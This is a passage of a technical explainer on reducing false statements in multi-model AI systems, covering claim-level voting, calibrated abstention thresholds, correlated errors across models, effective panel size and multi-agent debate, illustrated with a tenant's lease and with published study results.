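One way around the problem is to vote on individual claims. The program generates several summaries of, say, the tenant's lease and splits one of them into single statements, such as "the notice period is ninety days" and "the tenant must give notice in writing". A model checks whether the other summaries support each statement, and the program deletes statements with too little support. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) checks single facts, whereas earlier detectors judged whole sentences or passages. Checking each fact separately helps because a sentence such as "the tenant must give ninety days' notice in writing" may be right about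 the writing and wrong about the ninety days.

Comparing 20 claims with four other summaries takes 80 judgments, in addition to writing the summaries. Splitting a summary into claims also loses information in several ways.

A summary may leave out a true claim for lack of space, so an omission doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. If the program counts omissions as votes against a claim, it will delete correct but unusual details, which may be the ones the tenant most needed. If it ignores omissions, an invented claim that appears in only one summary gets no votes against it.

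Splitting a summary into statements can also drop conditions. Suppose one summary reads "The tenant may leave early if she finds a replacement." A careless split produces "the tenant may leave early", which the other summaries may well support. Every statement can then pass the vote even though the text as a whole misleads the tenant. A conclusion can likewise lose the step that justified it. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists complex chains of reasoning and intertwined perspectives among the reasons why checks designed for short texts often fail on long ones.

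Deleting claims also can't add what every summary left out. If none of the summaries accounted for the tenant's plan to move in June, every claim could be fully supported and the result still wouldn't answer her question.

Some methods attach a statistical guarantee to the filtering. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes one, proposed by Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024, that scores every claim and deletes those below a threshold chosen in advance. The paper criticizes this method for applying one threshold to everything. A threshold strict enough for obscure topics will delete many true claims about familiar ones. A gentler option is to replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls conformal factuality. For example, "ninety days' notice" might become "several months' notice" or,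 if the guarantee doesn't cover that, "notice".

### Choosing when to abstain

A high threshold prevents more false statements but leaves more questions unanswered, sometimes many more. Jordanova (2026), of the fact-checking company Lenz, had five frontier models judge 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The models did not reach consensus on 63% of the 997 claims that received usable verdicts from all five. A system that answered only when the models reached consensus would have left those claims unanswered. Many of the disagreements were slight, however, and the furthest-apart verdicts differed by two or more points on only 23% of the claims.

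The obvious way to set a threshold is to run the system on questions with known answers, try several thresholds and keep the one with an acceptable error rate. But if we try enough of them, one may look good by chance. Learn-then-Test, a general statistical procedure, corrects for this. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions, α, and the acceptable risk that the procedure itself fails, δ.
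2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. Run the system on calibration questions with known answers. For each threshold, count how many questions it would answer, n, and how many of those answers are wrong, E.
4. Calculate the probability of seeing E or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were exactly α.
5. Keep the thresholds for which this probability is at most δ divided by the number of candidates.
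6. Of those, use the one that answers the most questions. If none remains, the system abstains on everything.

With α = 10%, δ = 5% and ten candidate thresholds, each must pass at the 0.5% level. If the system answers 200 calibration questions at a given threshold and makes 8 errors, the threshold passes, because a true error rate of 10% would produce 8 or fewer errors only 0.14% of the time. With 10 errors, that probability rises to 0.8%, and the threshold fails even though the observed error rate is only 5%. A small calibration set may certify no threshold, because even with no errors, the system must answer at least 51 questions for a threshold to pass, or 263 if α = 2%.

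The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among answered questions is no higher than α. This holds even if the confidence score is poor, because a poor score only makes the system abstain more. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are drawn independently from the same source. A hospital that calibrates on exam questions has no guarantee when it takes questions from patients, and any hospital has to recalibrate when its mix of patients changes.

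Wang and colleagues applied this to the unanimous MedQA answers, where agreement is always 100% and so can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. They scored each answer by whether the model's eight explanations supported one another and whether the answer held up against the counter-evidence. With α at 15%, the system answered 55% of these questions on average, and 9.0% of the answers it gave were wrong. They had to calibrate unanimous and disputed questions separately, because a simpler method that pooled them had an error rate of 15.7% against a target of 10%.

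In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) apply Learn-then-Test to systems in which several agents judge whether claims are true. They worry that agents with the same biases, or agents that defer to one another, can share an error that looks like strong agreement. Their method first lowers the system's confidence in a claim according to how much the agents disagree about the facts. For example, a claim that five agents all rate at 0.8 incurs no penalty, but a claim that four agents rate at 1 and the fifth rates at 0 does, even though both average 0.8. Calibration then uses the penalized scores to set a threshold for accepting claims.

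Their guarantee concerns the expected false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among those the system accepts. With a limit of 2%, the penalized scores reached a recall (the share of true claims accepted) of 71.7%, against 47.4% for simpler baselines under the same limit. In a batch with 600 true claims, the system would accept about 430 of them instead of 284, along with at most about nine false claims instead of six.

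The limit applies to the average over all accepted claims. A system could stay below 2% overall while making far more mistakes about drug doses than about capital cities, so a developer who cares about drug doses should calibrate on them separately. The penalty also has no effect when every agent confidently accepts the same false claim. If the calibration set contains enough such claims, the threshold will rise, and the system will accept fewer true claims as well. If the score can't separate these false claims from true ones at all, no threshold will meet the limit. For example, with agreement as the only score, no threshold could reduce the 13.4% error rate among unanimous answers on MedQA.

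## Choosing models that make different mistakes

When copies of one model agree on a false answer, neither a vote nor a threshold on agreement will catch it. Polling different models might, depending on how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

### Why models err together

Copies of one model can make the same choice even when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran on the same model and started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In fiction workshops that set no subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws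 images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. The agents made these matching choices without needing to coordinate deliberately, because they had the same model and nearly the same context.

Different models also have much in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suspect that developers have converged on similar training data, architectures and methods, and that some train their models on other models' output. Models that share a gap in their training data can then invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined made-up components in Rust code. It found that 55% of the nonexistent modules appeared in more than one model's code, compared with only 25% of the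 other nonexistent items. The paper suggests incomplete training data as the likely reason.

Models can also learn popular misconceptions from their training text. TruthfulQA is a test built around such misconceptions. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) used TruthfulQA questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal answer such as "I don't know". The best single model chose the falsehood 33.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several models chose it 36.4% of the time. A model trained to weigh the different answers chose it less often, at 26.1%.

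Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They excluded correct answers because any two accurate models will agree on many of those. On HELM, a Stanford collection of results from 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face collection with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

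Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But shared mistakes harm a vote equally, whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues also found that some pairs of models are more likely than others to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and having the same architecture added about 8. Accuracy also mattered. On HELM, their regression implies a rate of about 74% for two models from different developers that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some pairs' agreement is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, though Kim and colleagues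 knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend towards more similar mistakes in more capable models. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models pick the same option, and c_exp is what that probability would be if the models were just as accurate but independent. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions, so high agreement alone is little evidence that models make the same mistakes. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

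Similar mistakes also distort evaluation when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-form answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is judging will mark the resulting error as correct, so a verifier from another company is not necessarily an independent check.

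### How many votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have long had a similar problem: interviewing ten people in one household tells them less than interviewing ten people across a city. Their correction, usually credited to Leslie Kish, gives the effective number of votes as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If each vote has variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the average of n votes has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

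Nine voters with r = 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent voters (9/4.52). Adding more voters hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.3 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as judges on four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible explanation. These three tests concern inference in everyday language, and the correct label is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses. Kohli scored each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, calculated the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges, and put the average into the formula.

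| Test (1,000 items each) | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, but on MNLI the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16 votes instead of 2.18.

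Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop them from making the same mistakes. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

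The judges' errors might correlate partly because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which the human annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of it, though different items may be hard for models. The labels could also inflate the correlation, since models that share a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence would all be marked wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine-model panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

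Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three inference tests and found that the whole panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. They also measured how closely the split among the judges matched the split among human annotators. By that measure, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, so its value depends on what it is used for.

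A panel can be useful even if its effective size is only two. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The formula for effective size measures how much averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't predict whether a vote will beat the best voter, because that also depends on how much better that voter is than the rest.

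### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model in a panel gets a question wrong, no rule for choosing among their answers can get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a ceiling. If all the models fail on a share b of the questions, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − b

for any vote, and for any router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. The most that such a scheme can add to the best single model is the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus b.

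Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers, from the frontier models of mid-2026 to small open ones. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. So b is 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and the ceiling is 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. The true b could still be as high as 3%. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free-form answers, all the models failed on the same 10 (12.7%). Universal failure is rare on multiple-choice questions partly because at least one model in a large group will guess correctly. Developers whose users ask open questions should therefore measure b on open questions.

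The ceiling applies to accuracy but not to hallucination, because a system can still abstain on questions that no member can answer. It also doesn't apply to a system that produces a new answer, such as by running a program or merging partial answers.

#### Why pairwise correlations can't reveal the ceiling

Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a larger group fails together. In this invented example, two panels of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

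| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Ceiling (1 − b) | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 70% | 90% |

If the errors are spread evenly among the models, each model in both panels is wrong on 20 questions, and each pair is wrong together on 10. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.375, and both panels have 1.7 effective votes. But panel A's vote is less accurate than any of its members, while panel B's is more accurate. Panel A also has the higher ceiling, but a vote can't reach it because when only one model is correct, the others outvote it.

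Real models fail together more often than their correlations suggest. On MATH-500, Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs, and it predicted that 2.3% of problems would defeat all 67 models, less than half the actual figure. Chen explains this with a simple model in which a share π of questions defeats everyone, and each of m models fails independently on the rest with probability α:

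b = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but π remains. With π = 5% and α = 20%, b is 5.8% for three models and almost exactly 5% for ten.

#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law, without documents or web access. A majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

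The vote did score higher than the average model, which got about 75%, and only four of the 15 models beat the vote. It would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But Manrique and colleagues found that Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant, and anyone who had tested the models could have used Gemini alone, with a fifteenth of the calls. A vote among only the strongest models would have been a fairer test of the remedy.

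Manrique and colleagues are too generous in interpreting the figure of 98.4% to mean that the group "knows" nearly all the answers but can't extract them by voting. If 15 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. These models did much better than guessing, but when only one of the 15 is right, it may just have been lucky.

All 15 models missed the same five questions. One depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a concrete answer instead. Another question, which only one model got right, contained an error by its writers. A measured b therefore reflects faults in the test as well as gaps in the models' knowledge.

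#### Finding the model that is right

A router could in principle get more questions right than a vote does. On a mixture of well-known tests, Chen found that always picking a correct model when one existed would raise accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. But on questions held back from training, a trained router reached only 90.6%, against 90.1% for the best single model. Two routers with more elaborate designs did worse than the best single model. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question from a description of the models' strengths, it chose the best overall model every time. A question's wording apparently gives little indication of which strong model will get it wrong.

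### Whether mixing models helps

Mixture-of-Agents, the layered method that Wunderlich and colleagues tested with copies of one model, began as a way to combine different models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a version using only open models. It scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. This result didn't show whether the benefit came from using different models or just from merging several answers.

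In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a two-layer mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which takes six answers from the best of those models. The same model merged the answers in both cases. On AlpacaEval, the mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA 65.7%. The best model scored 53.1% on its own and the weakest 25.4%, so mixing replaced some of the best model's drafts with worse ones. AlpacaEval measures the preferences of a GPT-4-based judge, not truthfulness, but the pattern was similar on tests with definite answers. With three specialist models for general knowledge, code and mathematics, Self-MoA using the right specialist outperformed all 13 mixtures on each test. On a combined test designed to favor mixing, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

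Across more than 200 experiments, Li, Lin and colleagues found that both quality and diversity improved the results, but quality mattered more. A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to explain why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept the same false claim with probability

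p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 15% of false claims, and whose errors correlate at r = 0.36, will both accept 6.8% of false claims. If a developer replaces one with a less similar model that lowers r to 0.26 but accepts 25% of false claims, the shared rate rises to 7.8%, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in diversity.

Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from pairing models from different families, even when accuracy was about equal. They trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

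Mixing models has worked better when they are of similar quality. Chen first tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, and on a hard test, voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best model. Chen then chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed group was on average 2.7 points more accurate than the best model answering repeatedly, and it was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

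*Think More or Read More?* (2026) extends the effective-votes formula to mixed groups. If a growing group contains equal numbers of copies of s models, its effective size approaches

s / (r_w + (s − 1)r_b)

where r_w is the correlation between copies of the same model and r_b is the correlation between different models. With Chen's figures of 0.80 and 0.42, copies of one model can never be worth more than 1.25 votes, while six models can approach 2.1. That is a real improvement, though a modest one for the trouble of running six models.

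Results also vary by task. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on a set of formal logic problems, a mixture of models outperformed the same number of agents all running the best single model, even when those agents had varied prompts.

#### Selecting for diversity without an answer key

Tieman and Markou tried to choose diverse models without knowing which questions they get wrong. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of models with a file compressor. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves space. For texts x and y, with C standing for compressed size, the distance is

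(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes (roughly, the characters) in each response, and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions didn't predict. This removes the effects of length and of how often each one occurs. What remains reflects how the responses are organized, which they treat as a clue to how the models produce text.

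Out of 501,942 possible five-model panels, they took the 200 that scored highest for diversity and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. A panel gave an answer if at least three members agreed and otherwise abstained. Per 100 questions, the results were:

| | Diverse panels | Equally capable random panels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Abstained | 16.2 | 15.7 |

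The diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. This is one of the few direct results on false statements, and the 95% interval for the reduction was 0.35 to 2.17 wrong answers per 100 questions. When four of five members had to agree, the diverse panels mainly abstained more often, and they made no fewer errors than the other panels for the same number of questions answered. Tieman and Markou compared panels only with other panels, so the result doesn't show that a diverse panel beats the best single model. They also used benchmarks with short, definite answers and didn't test agents that use tools.

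Small changes to an existing panel may also help. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best changes removed strong judges that duplicated one another and added judges that individually ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They searched many panels on a fixed set of items, so part of that gain could be luck.

### Measuring shared errors on one's own questions

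Published correlations are a weak guide to a particular job, since they vary with the task, the format and the models. A developer can measure them directly:

1. Collect questions that resemble the intended work, in the same format, and establish the right answers. Kohli's estimates of effective votes settled down at about 200 items. Set aside a further group of questions for the final comparison.
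2. Have each candidate model answer every question independently, with the same documents and the same permission to abstain. Have the most accurate model answer several times.
3. Record the answers themselves as well as whether they are right. Two models that give different wrong answers do less harm to a vote than two that give the same one.
4. Calculate each model's accuracy, the correlation of errors for each pair, and b.
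5. Read every question that all the models missed, and remove those with a wrong answer key or a missing document.
6. On the questions set aside, compare the chosen panel with the best single model, both answering once and voting with itself on the same budget. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ that are both wrong on a share p₁₂ of the questions, the correlation is

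r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model answers 40 of 200 questions wrong, another answers 50 wrong, and 25 of those questions are the same. If the errors were independent, we would expect an overlap of only 10 questions. The formula gives r = 0.43.

An estimate of how many independent evaluations a group of models provides should use their errors, not their raw votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages. But that number should vary, because some packages are relevant and others aren't. Five perfect models would always agree, so this method would count them as only one evaluation.

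If 1 − b is barely above the accuracy of the best single model, no voting scheme or router can improve much on that model, and the developer needn't test any. If 1 − b is much higher, improvement is possible but not guaranteed. Questions that every model gets wrong are also rare enough that a small test can miss them. If there are none in a test of 200 questions, the true b could still be about 1.8%. A system that abstains when agreement is below a threshold will still show users a false statement whenever enough models give the same wrong answer to pass it, so the developer needs to measure how often that happens.

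A developer without an answer key can still find some shared errors by asking models about opposite claims. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for how often both models accept a false claim. The true rate may be much higher, because two models can also both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues show that a developer can't tell this apart from agreement on the truth using unlabelled answers alone.

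## Letting the agents debate

A vote counts the agents' answers but not their reasons. If two of three agents make the same mistake, they outvote the third, even if it can point to the clause in the lease that proves them wrong. In a debate, the third agent can persuade the others before the vote, but they can also talk it out of the correct answer, so the value of a debate depends on which happens more often.

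### A debate step by step

Most debates meant to improve answers follow the procedure of Du and colleagues, in which all the agents have the same role:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. The program shows each agent its own previous answer along with the other agents' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may be the same as its last one.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the agents agree or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.
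5. The program takes a majority vote of the latest answers.

Suppose the tenant asks three agents whether she may leave before the end of the term. Two answer no, because the lease runs for twelve months. The third answers yes and cites a clause on a later page that lets her leave after six. A vote would return "no". In a debate, the first two agents may look up the clause and change their answers. But the third agent also sees that the other two disagree, and may conclude that it misread the clause. Either way, all three can end up agreeing, and someone who sees only their final answers can't tell whether they agreed on the right one.

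The instructions in step 2 are usually short. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) followed Du and colleagues in asking each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer. They didn't tell the agents how reliable their peers were.

### Rounds, readers, sides and judges

Running a fixed number of debate rounds makes the amount of computation predictable. Stopping as soon as the agents agree uses less, but if they all start with the same mistake, they never debate it.

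The developer also decides which replies each agent reads. In a full exchange, every agent reads every other agent's reply. In a sparse exchange, each agent reads only some of the replies, such as those from its two neighbors in a ring, which takes less compute. In a centralized exchange, one agent reads all the replies and writes the updated answer.

Even the order of the messages can affect the result. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten agents debate for one round and varied the order in which they read one another's answers. Putting the correct answers last raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by 22.8 points on a test of logical deduction, and GPT-4o-mini's by 3 to 4 points. A developer can't do this without already knowing the answers. When the researchers instead put the most common answer last, the gains fell to 8.8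 and 2.0 points. The arguments were the same in every order, so their quality can't explain these differences.

Another option is to assign each agent a side. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater has to defend a given answer while an opponent defends the alternative. The debaters reason in private, and a judge reads only their finished arguments. Each debater must also find the opponent's strongest correct point and either accept it or show its limits. Assigned sides guarantee that one agent objects, even if every agent would have made the same mistake alone. But such a debate needs a judge, because a final vote would be meaningless when the agents didn't choose their answers.

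A related design gives the agents different jobs. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), a "Constructor" builds a case, an "Auditor" looks for its flaws and a "Synthesizer" writes the final answer. Using essay grading, the paper tested whether the probabilities the model gave to its own words could reveal seriously flawed reasoning. This worked fairly well for the Constructor (AUROC 0.804) but much less well for the Auditor (0.634), so developers can't rely on it to tell when the Auditor is wrong.

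A judge can also decide between agents that chose their own sides, which is useful when there are only two and a vote may tie. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran five-round debates between copies of Qwen3-32B and between copies of Llama 3.3 70B. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, adding a judge raised the accuracy of two Qwen agents from 66.6% to 71.1% and that of two Llama agents from 62.0% to 65.6%. The judge was Qwen in both cases, and Qwen alone scored 66.5%, so the Llama pair may have improved simply because a better model was added. The judge added only 0.7 to 1.9 points when there were three debaters, who can usually settle a disagreement by majority.

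### The first results, and a problem with the scoring

In their original experiments, Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Debate raised the factual accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists from 66.0% for a single agent to 73.8%, and accuracy on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 63.9% to 71.1%. A single agent that reviewed its own answer reached 68.3% on the biographies and only 57.7% on MMLU, so debate helped more than self-review. But the factuality tests didn't include a majority vote, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discussion and how much from having three answers.

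Du and colleagues did include a vote in their tests of arithmetic and school mathematics, and debate beat it. Choi and colleagues later found that such a lead can depend on how the scoring program finds the final answer in each reply. If it looks in the wrong place, it marks a correct reply as wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, first with the scoring method of Du and colleagues and then with an instruction to put the answer in a fixed format:

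| Accuracy on GSM8K | Earlier scoring method | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Debate, two rounds | 75.3% | 88.7% |
| Majority vote | 67.0% | 94.0% |

Debate scores eight points higher than the vote in the first column and five points lower in the second. A developer should therefore read some of the replies marked wrong before crediting debate with an improvement. The reversal doesn't prove the original results wrong, since Du and colleagues used a different model.

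### Debate compared with a vote

With the fixed format, Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a model on seven tests. They compared the vote after each debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. The difference between the two is what the discussion added. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Full exchange, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
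| Full exchange, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Full exchange, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse exchange, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse exchange, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Centralized exchange, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralized exchange, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better than every debate, and more discussion usually made the results worse. The best debates beat a single agent by 1.7 points for Qwen and 7.9 for Llama. The agents wrote 15 replies in a full exchange of two rounds but only five for the vote, so a lack of computation doesn't explain why debate did worse.

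Most of Qwen's loss came from mathematics. On 100 arithmetic problems, the vote got 99 right and the two-round full exchange got 76. Without the arithmetic problems and GSM8K, the full exchange would have been slightly ahead of the vote, at 70.3% to 69.1%. For Llama, the vote would still have led, at 66.1% to 64.7%.

With Qwen, every debate setting beat the vote on two tests. On professional medicine, the best setting scored 81.6% against the vote's 79.4%, a lead of six questions. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the best scored 85.7% against 83.0%, a lead of eight. With Llama, the vote beat every debate on both tests. On a test of picking which of two responses people preferred, half of the debates across the two models beat the vote, but no method scored above 54%, and guessing would score about 50%. On formal logic, one Qwen debate is reported as scoring 55.6% in one place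 and 52.4% in another, so it's unclear whether it beat the vote's 54.0%.

Choi and colleagues also gave the five Qwen agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate then scored 84.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On GSM8K, where the personas included a lawyer and an economist, the vote still did better, with 93.7% to debate's 89.0%. With larger models, the two methods scored nearly the same. The best debates among three GPT-4 agents were within one point of the vote on all four tests, and the best with Qwen2.5-32B were within half a point on both of its tests.

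None of these tests let the agents decline to answer, so they show how often each system was right but not how it would behave with that option. The only test with longer texts used 30 news summaries. Debate barely changed how many words the summaries shared with a reference version, a measure that can't detect invented facts.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. When the agent reads a reply, it adds one to the count for the answer in that reply.

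Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its probability of answering correctly is 3/5, or 0.6. It now reads a reply from one peer, which is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the counts become 4 and 2, and the agent's probability rises to 0.667. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 and 3, and it falls to 0.5. On average, the new probability is

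0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is exactly where the agent started. More generally, if an agent has a count of a for the right answer out of a total of S, and reads m replies that are each right with probability q, its expected probability afterwards is

(a + mq) / (S + m)

When q equals a/S, this simplifies to a/S, so the process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A single debate may move the agent towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

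The theorem requires each agent's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. If an agent with a 0.8 probability of being right exchanges replies with one at 0.4, the first is expected to get worse and the second to improve. If both hold their beliefs equally firmly, their average probability of being right is expected to stay the same.

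An even stronger assumption is that every reply counts equally, so a careful proof adds no more to the count than a bare guess. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which the arguments make no difference, and we can't use it to determine whether real debates are like that.

Debate can make the final vote worse even when each agent's average chance of being right stays the same. If five agents with counts of 3 and 2 vote without debating, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they first hold one round in which each adds up all five answers, including its own, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. This is because the agents have all read the same replies, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

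The result changes if right and wrong answers are not equally persuasive. If a right reply adds 2 to its answer's count and a wrong one adds 1, the agent's expected probability of answering correctly rises from 0.6 to 0.629. If wrong replies add 2 and right ones add 1, it falls to 0.571. These small effects could add up over several rounds.

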